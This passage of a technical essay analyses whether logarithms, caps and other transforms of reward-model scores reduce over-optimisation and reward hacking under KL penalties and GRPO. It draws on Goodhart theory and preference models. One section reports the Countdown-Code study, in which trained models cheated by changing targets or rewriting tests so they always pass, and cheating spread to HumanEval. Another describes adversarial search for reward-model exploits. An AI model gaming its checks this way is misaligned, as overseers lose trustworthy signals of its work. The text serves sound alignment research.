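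Balashankar and colleagues then trained PaLM 2 language models on dialogue and summarisation tasks, with a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge. Their method improved win rates by 3–8% over other training methods when the evaluation kept the best or worst of several samples.

They also checked how far raw scores differ from percentiles, using 100 responses to each of ten prompts. The average gap was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Applying a square root, square or cube to every score left the gap above 0.15, whereas a conversion based on each prompt's own scores reduced it to 0.02. The relation between scores and percentiles varied from prompt to prompt, so a single curve for all prompts, such as a plain logarithm, could not correct the gap.

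For training, they used an approximation that takes less compute and needs only the median score for each prompt. With scores between 0 and 1, it raises each score to the power that turns the median into 0.5. A prompt with a median of 0.2 gets an exponent of about 0.43, which compresses high scores, while a prompt with a median of 0.8 gets an exponent of about 3.1, which spreads them out.

An appendix to *InfAlign* reports a test of whether calibration reduces reward hacking. Balashankar and colleagues added a phrase to the start of every preferred response in the preference data, using "Sure" for the helpfulness data and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" for the harmlessness data. In the test set they added the phrases to the rejected responses instead, so a reward model that had learned to rely on the phrase would choose wrongly. Calibrated reward models were more accurate on this test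 set than uncalibrated ones.

This result is weaker support for percentiles than it appears. Converting finished scores to percentiles can't change which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher, so it can't improve accuracy on such pairs. The calibration in the appendix instead trains the reward model with a loss on individual responses, which presumably produced the improvement. The test also didn't include training a policy against the reward model.

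### Rewards with only two values

In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker often gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Any transform of such a reward is a straight line, because a straight line can always join two points:

f(r) = f(0) + (f(1) − f(0)) · r.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, but log(1 + r) turns pass–fail rewards of 0 and 1 into 0 and 0.693, which is the same as multiplying every reward by 0.693. Under a KL penalty, this has the same effect as dividing β by 0.693, which a developer could do directly.

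GRPO removes even this effect. Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct responses get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. After log(1 + r), the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.693 times as large, and the advantages are the same as before. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which makes a negligible difference.)

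A logarithm can still act on the probability of success rather than the reward. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several common algorithms maximise the average of some increasing function of p, the policy's chance of answering a given question correctly. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm that weights each response by its reward, maximises p itself. A form of rejection sampling that trains on the average of the correct responses approximately maximises log p. GRPO approximately maximises the arcsine of √p.

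The logarithm comes from the averaging. REINFORCE divides by the total number of samples, so a question with few correct answers produces a small update. Dividing by the number of correct answers instead makes the update about 1/p times as large, and 1/p is the slope of log p. The slopes of the three functions show how much weight each algorithm gives to improving p on questions of different difficulty:

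| Chance of success | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling (log p) | GRPO (idealised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.01 | 10 |

The weight of 100 would require a very large number of samples. With eight samples per question, a policy with a 1% chance of success usually gets no correct answers and the algorithm skips the question, which reduces the average weight to about 7.7.

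A sufficiently flexible policy maximises all three functions by always answering correctly. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any h to the plain probability, although the choice may affect how training proceeds. The logarithm gives more weight to hard questions, which could do harm if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose a policy can't solve a question, but the checker wrongly accepts 1% of its answers. All the answers it is rewarded for are then wrong, and rejection sampling with eight samples would reinforce them about 7.7 times as strongly as REINFORCE would.

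### False passes in Countdown-Code

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task in which they could measure this kind of cheating exactly. A model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, a second file contains the test, and it can edit both. The training reward is 1 if the test passes and 0 otherwise. A separate true reward, used only for evaluation, checks the arithmetic against the original problem.

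A model can therefore earn a reward of 1 by solving the problem, by changing the target to a number it can reach, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The last two are false passes, and no transform of the reward can separate them from an honest solution, because any function gives equal outputs for equal inputs. The researchers also rewarded correct formatting, so the total reward had more than two values, but an honest solution and a false pass with the same formatting still received the same total.

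Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on the task with GRPO. Two learned to cheat, and the other six improved at the real task. One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, eventually cheated about 60% of the time, always by changing the target.

The researchers then trained the models on solutions written by a stronger one, a common preliminary step. They collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those were false passes, which the filter missed because it used the same test. After this step, several models that had not learned to cheat before did so during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a cheating rate of 96.3% when it always chose its most probable next word, and almost all of its exploits rewrote the test. Llama3.1-8B still hardly cheated, so the effect depends on the model as well as the reward.

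Cheating also spread to other programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding tasks, Khalifa and colleagues used another model to identify solutions that copied answers from the visible tests. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed those tests, the share that copied answers rose from 3% before this training to 38% afterwards.

The most effective remedies used information that was missing from the original reward. When the researchers removed the false passes from the o4-mini data before training, cheating stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. Penalising false passes during reinforcement learning kept cheating below 20% while the true reward continued to improve. Khalifa and colleagues point out that such a penalty doesn't require checking the arithmetic, because every exploit in this task involves tampering with a file,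 which a comparison with the original files would reveal. Strict instructions not to alter the tests also suppressed cheating, but the true reward fell to zero.

A penalty gives false passes a different reward from honest solutions, so compression would have an effect again, and it would weaken the penalty. The largest penalty Khalifa and colleagues tried reduced the reward for a false pass from 1 to 0.25. Applying log(1 + r) would turn 0.25 into 0.223 and 1 into 0.693, raising the reward for a false pass from 25% to 32% of the reward for an honest solution.

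## How compression changes a policy trained with a KL penalty

Compression can change the outcome of training when scores take many values and the algorithm uses their size as well as their order. The case for the proposal is strongest in training against a reward model with a KL penalty, because the reward model gives many different scores and their size determines how far the policy should move from its starting point.

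### Exponential and power reweighting

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that the best policy under a KL penalty reweights starting probabilities by exp(r/β). For a single prompt, let p(y) be the starting probability of response y, and define

Z = Σ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) and q\*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

Solving the second definition for the reward gives r = β log(q\*/p) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective for any policy q gives

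E[r] − β · KL(q ‖ p) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q\*).

Only the last term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so q\* is the best policy. The proof requires Z to be finite, which Dymetman notes is always true when the list of possible responses is finite or the rewards have an upper limit.

Replacing r with log r turns the exponential into a power, because exp((log r)/β) = r^(1/β):

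- raw reward: q\*(y) is proportional to p(y) · exp(r/β)
- log reward: q\*(y) is proportional to p(y) · r^(1/β)

With raw reward, each extra point multiplies a response's odds by e^(1/β). With log reward, each doubling of the score multiplies the odds by 2^(1/β). Suppose two responses start out equally likely and score 100 and 3. At β = 1, raw reward makes the higher-scoring response about 10⁴² times as likely as the other, while log reward makes it about 33 times as likely.

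The same power rule appears in research on GFlowNets, which are models trained to sample outcomes in proportion to their reward instead of seeking the single best one. *SkillFlow* (2026) proves that maximising the average log reward plus a bonus for randomness produces a model that samples outcomes in proportion to their reward raised to a power.

Changing the penalty can have a similar effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergence of order α, which charges more for making a few responses vastly more likely. Unless the limit on divergence is very loose, the best policy multiplies starting probabilities by

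(r − t)^(1/(α − 1)) for scores above a threshold t, and by zero below it.

At α = 2, the multiplier grows in proportion to the score's excess over the threshold t, which depends on how much divergence the designer allows. With a log reward at β = 1, the multiplier is instead proportional to the score itself.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a policy can give three responses to a prompt. The poor response has a score and a true value of 1, the good one has a score and a true value of 3, and the exploit has a score of 100 but a true value of 0. Their starting probabilities are 0.600, 0.399 and 0.001, so the average true value is 1.80.

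With log reward and β = 1, each response's starting probability is multiplied by its score, giving 0.600 for the poor response, 1.197 for the good one and 0.100 for the exploit. Dividing by their sum, 1.897, gives probabilities of 31.6%, 63.1% and 5.3%. The average true value rises to 2.21, and the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is 0.30 nats.

The same β restrains the policy by different amounts under raw and log rewards, so it is fairer to compare them at the same KL divergence. With raw rewards, the policy reaches a KL divergence of 0.30 nats at β = 21.7. It then gives the exploit a probability of 8.4%, and the average true value falls to 1.69, which is worse than without training.

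| Reward | β | Poor | Good | Exploit | True value | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 60% | 40% | 0.1% | 1.80 | 0 |
| Raw | 21.7 | 53% | 39% | 8% | 1.69 | 0.30 |
| Logarithm | 1 | 32% | 63% | 5% | 2.21 | 0.30 |
| Capped at 10 | 1.9 | 33% | 61% | 6% | 2.17 | 0.30 |
| Capped at 3 | 1.2 | 22% | 78% | 0.2% | 2.55 | 0.30 |
| Raw | 12.5 | 16% | 12% | 72% | 0.52 | 4.39 |
| Logarithm | 0.5 | 4% | 25% | 70% | 0.80 | 4.39 |

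At 0.30 nats, both rewards make the exploit roughly 100 times more likely relative to the poor response, but log reward triples the good response's odds against the poor one, while raw reward improves them by only 10%. The difference between 1 and 3 is small on a scale that runs to 100, so almost all of the policy's change under raw reward is towards the exploit. Compression helps here mainly by restoring the influence of the ordinary scores, which are correct.

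The benefit depends on the penalty staying strong. With β = 0.5, log reward squares the scores, and the exploit gets 70% of the probability. For log reward, β = 1 happens to be close to the best choice, and any β below about 0.65 gives a lower true value than no training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point where further optimisation starts to reduce true quality the "hacking threshold". Raw reward also has one in this example, near β = 57, but its true value never gets above 1.81. The logarithm therefore allows much more improvement before the decline but does not prevent it.

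Compression does better in this example because the extreme score is false. If the third response really were worth 100, log reward at β = 1 would give an average true value of 7.5, compared with 10.1 for raw reward at the same divergence. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) also uses a small, exactly solvable set of outputs, and finds that which behaviour each optimisation method favours depends on where the scoring error lies.

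### A cap instead of a logarithm

Capping the reward at 3 gives the exploit the same score as the good response. Training then multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the good response stays 399 times as likely as the exploit, whose probability cannot exceed 0.25% however small β becomes. As β approaches zero, the capped policy's average true value approaches 2.99, while a policy trained on the log reward would almost always produce the exploit.

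A cap at 10 leaves the exploit seven points ahead of the good response. At a divergence of 0.30 nats, the cap performs about as well as the logarithm, but at β = 1 the exploit already makes up 70% of responses, and its share approaches 100% as β falls. A cap removes the incentive to produce the exploit only if the cap is no higher than the best genuine score. But a cap can also be too low. If the policy could also produce a response that scored 8 and deserved it, a cap at 3 would give that response the same reward as the one worth 3.

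### Catastrophic Goodhart

The three-response example has a highest possible score. The contrast between raw and compressed rewards becomes sharper when scores have a heavy tail. In symbols, a score U has a heavy tail if

e^(tx) · P(U > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a KL penalty can make up for errors in a reward model. They write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. In their first theorem, they prove that if scores under the starting policy have a heavy tail and a finite average, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is another distribution of scores with an average above M and a KL divergence below ε. They also prove that a language model's policy can produce such a distribution, because the reward depends only on the finished text.

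The proof takes a high score t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average. The cost in KL is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)).

With a heavy tail, log(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t increases.

For example, suppose the chance of a score above s is 1/s² for s ≥ 1, so that the average score is 2. One response in a trillion then scores above a million. A policy that produces such a response once in 10,000 times, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average score of about 202. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.0017 nats. If the extreme scores are errors, the policy's true quality has barely changed, because 9,999 of every 10,000 responses are the same as before.

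Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The reward rises without limit while true quality gets no better than the starting policy's. They point out that such policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that actual training may not find them.

Light tails give a better result. If scores have a light tail, limiting the KL divergence also limits the average score, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the limit does. If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, average true quality grows without bound as β approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues found a similar dependence on tails in a simpler model of optimisation, which keeps every response scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected responses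 returns to its starting level if the errors are heavy-tailed enough, but keeps rising if they are light-tailed enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also concluded that the tail of the error determines whether optimising a measure becomes useless or harmful.

The favourable theorem depends heavily on error being independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality V follows a standard normal distribution and only responses with V between −1 and 1 have any error. The errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality. Nearly all of the extreme scores therefore go to middling responses, and the average quality of the top-scoring responses returns to zero, its starting value.

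Optimisation can also be harmful when errors depend on response quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, constructed a case in which poor responses tend to have larger, heavy-tailed errors. As the proxy score increases, expected quality falls to its minimum. In their example, quality falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so making a tail lighter does not always help.

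### What a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents

Kwa and colleagues remark that a light-tailed or bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. This is the clearest theoretical support for compressing rewards, but it has two qualifications.

The bound must apply to each response's score. If a designer instead applies a sigmoid to the policy's average reward, a few enormous scores can still push the average to where the sigmoid is nearly flat. Extra reward adds almost nothing there, so the best remaining way to improve the objective is to reduce the KL divergence from the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues argue that all near-optimal policies would then have about the same true quality as the starting policy.

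Compression can also introduce error when extreme rewards are accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits and losses have heavy tails. If a designer clips its rewards to a fixed range, the agent gets the same reward for a ruinous loss as for any other loss beyond the lower limit.

Dymetman's condition that Z must be finite makes it possible to compare the logarithm with a cap. The following is a derivation from that condition, not a published result about reward models. Suppose the starting policy's scores follow a power law with exponent a:

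P(r > s) = s^(−a) for s ≥ 1.

With raw reward, Z is the integral of a · s^(−a−1) · exp(s/β). The exponential eventually outgrows any power of s, so the integral is infinite for every β. No best policy exists, because another policy can always achieve a higher objective.

With log reward, exp(s/β) becomes s^(1/β), and the integral is

Z = ∫ a · s^(1/β − a − 1) ds, from s = 1 to infinity.

This is finite only when 1/β is less than a, or

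β > 1/a.

Above this threshold, the best policy's scores follow another power law, with the smaller exponent a − 1/β. At or below the threshold, no best policy exists, as with raw reward.

With a reward capped at B, Z can't exceed exp(B/β), so a best policy exists for every β above zero.

| Reward | Values of β with a best policy | If a = 2 | If a = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | None | None |
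| Logarithm | β > 1/a | β > 0.5 | β > 0.2 |
| Capped | All | All | All |

The logarithm of a power-law score has an exponential tail, P(log r > x) = e^(−ax), which is light by the definition above. Kwa and colleagues' result for light tails therefore applies, and any fixed limit on KL also limits the average log reward. The threshold still matters when KL is penalised with a fixed coefficient β instead of capped. At large divergences, each extra nat of KL adds about 1/a to the average log reward and β to the penalty, so if β is below 1/a, the penalised objective keeps rising as KL grows.

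Real language models produce texts of limited length, so their scores have a maximum and Z is always finite. The threshold still indicates when the policy starts to concentrate on the highest scores. Suppose a = 2 and the power law stops at a score of one million. With log reward, about one response in a million scores above 500,000 when β = 1, and about three quarters do when β = 0.25.

Developers often use much smaller coefficients. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that researchers using GRPO with checkable answers reduced β from 0.04 to 0.001, and in several cases removed the penalty. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) used 0.0001 and zero with a learned reward model. With log reward, a coefficient of 0.04 would require a tail exponent above 25, and 0.001 would require one above 1,000.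 This comparison is rough, because these coefficients were chosen for other reward scales and training usually stops before it reaches the best policy. But it suggests that a developer who switches to log rewards would need to choose β again, since keeping the old value could remove most of the protection.

Even above the threshold, the logarithm does not guarantee the favourable result for light-tailed errors. That result requires the reward to be true quality plus an independent light-tailed error, and log(V + X) does not generally have that form. If true quality V is bounded and X is an independent power-law error, the highest scores carry almost no information about quality. As β falls towards 1/a, the policy shifts towards outputs with those scores, and its average true quality returns to its starting value.

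### How heavy the tails of real reward models are

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) with each of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts both looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails.

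Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. The Hill estimator, which approaches 1/a for a power law with exponent a, was about 0.20 for the highest scores. If the tail were a power law, its exponent would be about 5, and log reward would need a β above 0.2. But the estimate was unstable, and Kwa and colleagues considered the data consistent with a light tail. They give more weight to the results for Llama's texts, because random tokens are a poor model of a starting policy.

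Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, which requires a large gain in score for a small KL divergence. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

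More recent measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined a Skywork-Reward-V2 model's scores for partial solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. In nine additional examples, the full distributions were lopsided or had several peaks, but a normal curve fitted the top 20% of scores well. The top 20% is still far from the one-in-a-million responses that strong optimisation might find. Zhang and colleagues also describe widely used open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) treats the tail's shape as varying between prompts, so one measurement for a whole reward model could miss the prompts that matter.

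Optimisation can also find extreme scores that ordinary sampling misses. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to attack the Skywork reward model that had scored the AIME solutions. The language model searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, even if the text was nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a second reward model's score for the decoded text rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties, the tail was less pronounced and the second score levelled off instead of falling.

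Zhang and colleagues also tested something close to the reverse of logarithmic compression. They raised the size of each proxy reward to the power κ while keeping its sign, using κ = 1, 6, 8 and 10. This stretches the gaps between large rewards but keeps the responses in the same order. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with GRPO and a KL coefficient of 1, and judged it with a stronger reward model. With the stretched rewards, the scores from the stronger model rose and then collapsed as training moved the policy further from its starting point. Because the order of the responses was the same in every condition, the collapse is direct evidence that the shape of the reward scale can affect over-optimisation under a KL penalty. It doesn't show that shrinking the gaps in unmodified rewards would help, because every power tested was 1 or more.

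If most reward models already have light tails, the logarithm's main theoretical advantage addresses a problem they may not have. Light tails evidently don't prevent over-optimisation either. Kwa and colleagues suggest that over-optimisation occurred in Gao and colleagues' experiments because errors depend on quality, and that responses with high errors may have features people dislike. They also say the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

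### Where the scores stop being informative

The cap at 3 worked in the three-response example because the designer knew that no response deserved more than 3. The logarithm requires no cut-off, but it doesn't show where the reward model goes wrong. It reduces the advantage of a response scored 100 by the same amount whether or not the response deserves that score.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for the cut-off. For each percentile of the reward model's scores, they estimate the average true quality of the responses there. If this curve bends downwards near the top, higher scores have started to indicate worse responses. The logarithm doesn't affect the curve, since it leaves every response at the same percentile. Taking logs of heavy-tailed scores may give them a light tail, but it doesn't change which responses are in the top 1% or how good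 they are.

Drawing the curve requires responses whose true quality is known. Gui and colleagues used a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt from four language models, on five tasks with checkable answers. Across 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, failures at the top of the scale were rare, and all occurred in code generation. They used half of the data for each task to decide whether to limit the number of samples in best-of-n, and the other half to test the limit. Their statistic reliably predicted where a limit would help.

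In a separate test with 256 answers per problem, one reward model did well on mathematics problems when it was given the question. When it was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at four samples and had fallen by six percentage points at 256. The answers it scored in the top 1% were, on average, worse than a typical answer. The cut-off can therefore change with the information a reward model receives. Gui and colleagues also prove that no finite set of responses can rule out a downturn at larger sample sizes, so 32 responses per prompt provide little evidence about an exploit that appears once in a million.

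*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) estimates, without labelled outcomes, which differences in score are meaningful. When scoring answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one Skywork reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both had won titles. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who had not. To find unreliable differences, the method scores each response several times with random parts of the network switched off, then groups responses whose scores differ by no more than this variation would explain. All responses in a group receive the same reward.

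This method can remove differences that the reward model assigns inconsistently. But an exploit that scores 100 every time would still be alone in the top group.

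## Preference scores are already logarithmic and have no zero

The example with three responses treated scores of 1, 3 and 100 as plain numbers measured from a meaningful zero. But scores from a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry model are already logarithms, and the preference data don't determine where zero lies.

### What the score is a logarithm of

Give each response a strength v = exp(r). The chance that it beats a response with strength v′ is then

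σ(r − r′) = exp(r)/(exp(r) + exp(r′)) = v/(v + v′),

and the score is r = ln v. A response three times as strong as another wins 75% of comparisons, and its score is higher by ln 3, or 1.10 points.

Ralph Bradley, one of the two statisticians who developed the model, came to the problem through taste tests. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, calls the strengths "worths" and gives an example with four versions of one product. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons. The fitted worths were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, which predict that version 2 beats version 1 83% of the time, close to the observed 80%. Only the ratios between worths affect the predictions, so Bradley scales the worths to add up to 1. He suggests using log worth to measure where each product stands, and a reward model outputs this quantity directly.

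Taking the logarithm of a reward-model score therefore gives ln(ln v). Strengths v of 10, 100 and 10,000 have scores of 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2, and the logarithms of those scores are 0.83, 1.53 and 2.22. The score rises by a fixed amount each time the strength doubles, but the logarithm of the score rises by a fixed amount only when the strength is squared.

Under a KL penalty, the raw score multiplies a response's starting probability by exp(r/β). This equals v^(1/β), where v is the response's strength, so at β = 1 the multiplier is the strength itself. Using raw Bradley–Terry scores therefore already has the same effect on strengths as log reward had on the scores in the three-response example. The scores may also have a lighter tail than the strengths. If scores are normally distributed, as they roughly are for several open reward models, the strengths are lognormal and therefore heavy-tailed.

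Very large leads look doubtful on this reading. A 10-point lead implies that people would choose the lower-scoring response about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the exploit's 97-point lead over the good response implies about once in 10⁴². No set of human comparisons could confirm the second figure, so the network must have extrapolated to produce a lead that large. That is a good reason to distrust very large leads between responses, but not high scores as such.

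### From Fechner's steps to Luce's choice rule

Fechner built his scale of sensation from the smallest differences people can detect. Critics have long called his mathematics faulty, though Dzhafarov and Colonius defend it and blame much of the criticism on misreadings. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone found a way to build such a scale without measuring any stimulus.

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, starts from the fact that people judge the same pair of objects differently on different occasions. He supposes that each object produces an internal value that fluctuates around a typical level, and that people pick whichever object has the higher value at that moment. If the fluctuations are normal, independent and equally large for every object, the distance between two objects is

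S₁ − S₂ = 1.41 · z.

The unit is the standard deviation of one object's fluctuations, and z is the share of judgments in favour of object 1, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. If people choose object 1 in 84% of judgments, z is 1 and the objects are 1.41 units apart.

The formula contains no physical intensity, so Thurstone could apply it to handwriting, children's drawings and opinions on public issues, but he then had no outside standard of a correct answer. *The Measurement of Value* describes the unit as "frankly subjective", although the method still allows checks of internal consistency.

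The Bradley–Terry model differs from Thurstone's only in assuming that the difference between two internal values follows a logistic curve instead of a normal one. Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in practice. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that, given any number of options, people choose each one with a probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. With two options, this rule is the Bradley–Terry model.

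Earlier researchers had shown that Thurstone's model yields Luce's rule if the fluctuations follow a lopsided curve called the double exponential distribution. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) proved that no other distribution works once people choose among three options as well as two. He also derived the distribution from a simpler condition, that someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk should be equally likely to take coffee whether the tray holds one cup of each drink or five identical cups of each. Within Thurstone's framework, only this distribution satisfies the condition for every number of cups.

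If all responses start out equally likely and β = 1, the best policy under a KL penalty gives each response as often as Luce's rule predicts people would choose it from the full set.

Bradley–Terry strengths obey Weber's law exactly by construction, at least formally. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone restates the law in terms of errors, saying that if two stimuli stand in a given ratio, people correctly tell them apart in a fixed proportion of attempts. Similarly, a strength ratio of 3 gives a 75% win rate whether the strengths are 1 and 3 or 100 and 300. The formula r = ln v is then Fechner's law with strength in place of the stimulus.

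Strength isn't a physical quantity, however, and it depends on who is judging. Bradley describes a test in which two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first diet's estimated worth was 0.05 for one taster and 0.53 for the other.

Fechner's reasoning doesn't support a second logarithm. He needed the first because people require larger steps to notice a difference at higher intensities. Steps on the Bradley–Terry scale don't need to grow this way, since a one-point lead gives a 73% win rate at any score. Zhou and colleagues show that Weber's law would also hold if the internal response grew in proportion to the stimulus and its noise grew at the same rate. Noisier preference judgments at higher scores could similarly justify log r, but the Bradley–Terry model assumes the noise is the same at every score.

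A better argument for more compression is that a difference people can detect may not matter much to them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, consider two responses that beat a good reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their scores are 2.3 points apart, as are those of a response that ties with the reference and one that beats it 91% of the time. People would probably care far more about the second difference, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably detect the first. But this argument supports compressing scores above that of a good response to the same prompt, whereas a plain logarithm compresses from the reward model's arbitrary zero.

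### The constant that preferences leave open

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes no predicted preference. It also leaves the best policy under a KL penalty unchanged, because every response's probability is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Wang and colleagues confirmed this in training, where subtracting a reference score from every reward, with no other change, gave the same performance as the raw reward.

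The constant added to every score starts to matter once the designer takes a logarithm. The natural logarithms of 1 and 2 differ by 0.69, but adding 10 to both scores first shrinks the difference to 0.09. In every row below, the second response beats the first 73% of the time and the third beats the second 95% of the time.

| Scores of three responses | First gap after the logarithm | Second gap | Second gap divided by first |
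|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1.1, 4.1 | 2.40 | 1.32 | 0.55 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.3 |
| 11, 12, 15 | 0.087 | 0.223 | 2.6 |
| 101, 102, 105 | 0.0099 | 0.0290 | 2.9 |

Before the logarithm is applied, the second gap is always three times the first. With a large constant, the logarithm is almost a straight line over the range of the scores, so it hardly compresses them and mostly acts like a larger β. A small constant makes the first gap the bigger one. The strength of the compression therefore depends on the constant, which can't be determined from the preference data.

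The constant can also vary between prompts, because people only compare responses to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model scores two responses to one prompt 1 and 2, and two responses to another prompt 11 and 12. With raw rewards and β = 0.1, training multiplies the better response's odds by about 22,000 on both prompts. With log rewards it multiplies them by 1,024 on the first prompt and by 2.4 on the second, although people's preferences are equally strong on both.

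Liu, Shi and Sun, in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recommend either fixing the scores by some convention or relying only on the comparisons and rankings they imply. Measurement theorists give similar advice in a more general form. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* quotes Roberts's definition, under which a statement about measurements is meaningful if no permitted change of scale alters whether it is true. Adding a constant to every score preserves a one-point lead but can change whether one response scores twice as much as another, and the logarithm depends on such ratios. According to Narens and Mausfeld (1992), physicists have long discarded relationships that fail this kind of test, and Stevens brought similar ideas into psychology in the 1940s.

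Falmagne and Narens (1983) argue that natural conditions on changes of scale leave very few possible forms for an empirical law. Something similar holds for reward transforms. If adding a constant to the scores must leave the relative sizes of the gaps alone, the only smooth increasing transforms are straight lines and exponentials. One of the exponentials does compress high scores:

f(r) = −exp(−k·r), with k > 0.

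With k = 1, scores of 1, 2 and 5 have gaps of 0.23 and 0.13 after this transform. Adding 10 to the scores divides both gaps by about 22,000, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel that factor, except for the tiny constant in the denominator. So scores can in principle be compressed without a zero. The drawback is that gaps between very low scores become huge. The gap between −10 and −9, for example, becomes about 14,000, so one terrible response could make every other difference in its group negligible.

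### Repairs and the scales they introduce

The plain logarithm is also undefined for negative scores, which are common. For example, the Skywork model gave the three Wimbledon answers scores of −1.3, −18.8 and −19.3.

A common repair is log(1 + r), which works for scores above −1. It's the s = 1 case of log(1 + r/s), where s is the score at which the curve begins to bend noticeably. The step from 0 to 1 counts 7.3 times as much as the step from 9 to 10 when s = 1, but only 1.09 times as much when s = 100. Using log(1 + r) sets s to 1 without justifying that choice, and the result still depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero.

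The signed logarithm, sign(r) · log(1 + |r|/s), accepts any score and is the same as DreamerV3's symlog when s = 1. It turns the Wimbledon scores into −0.83, −2.99 and −3.01, which keeps their order, but it compresses very bad scores as strongly as very good ones. Whether training favours risky policies can also depend on where the arbitrary zero lies. Suppose one policy always gives responses scored −10, while another gives responses scored −20 and 0 equally often. The signed logarithm averages −2.40 for the steady policy and −1.52 for the variable one, so training favours the variable policy. If the designer first adds 30 to every score, the averages become 3.04 and 2.92, and training favours the steady policy.

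Another quick fix is to subtract the lowest score in the batch and add a small number, such as 0.01, to keep everything positive. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 then become 0.01, 1.01 and 2.01, and the gaps between their logarithms are 4.6 and 0.69. If the batch also contains a response scored −20, both gaps shrink to about 0.04. Training would therefore treat the same three responses differently depending on whether the batch contains an unrelated bad one.

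Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt is a more principled fix. The unknown constant appears in both scores, so it cancels, and the difference is the log-odds that people would prefer the response to the reference. Responses worse than the reference still have negative scores, so the designer needs a transform that accepts negative values, such as the log-sigmoid that Wang and colleagues derive.

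Their experiments suggest that the reference matters a lot. Applying the log-sigmoid to raw helpfulness scores, which amounts to using zero as the reference for every prompt, worked worse than using no transform. If the reference is too low, the curve flattens while responses still need improvement. If it is too high, the transform has almost no effect.

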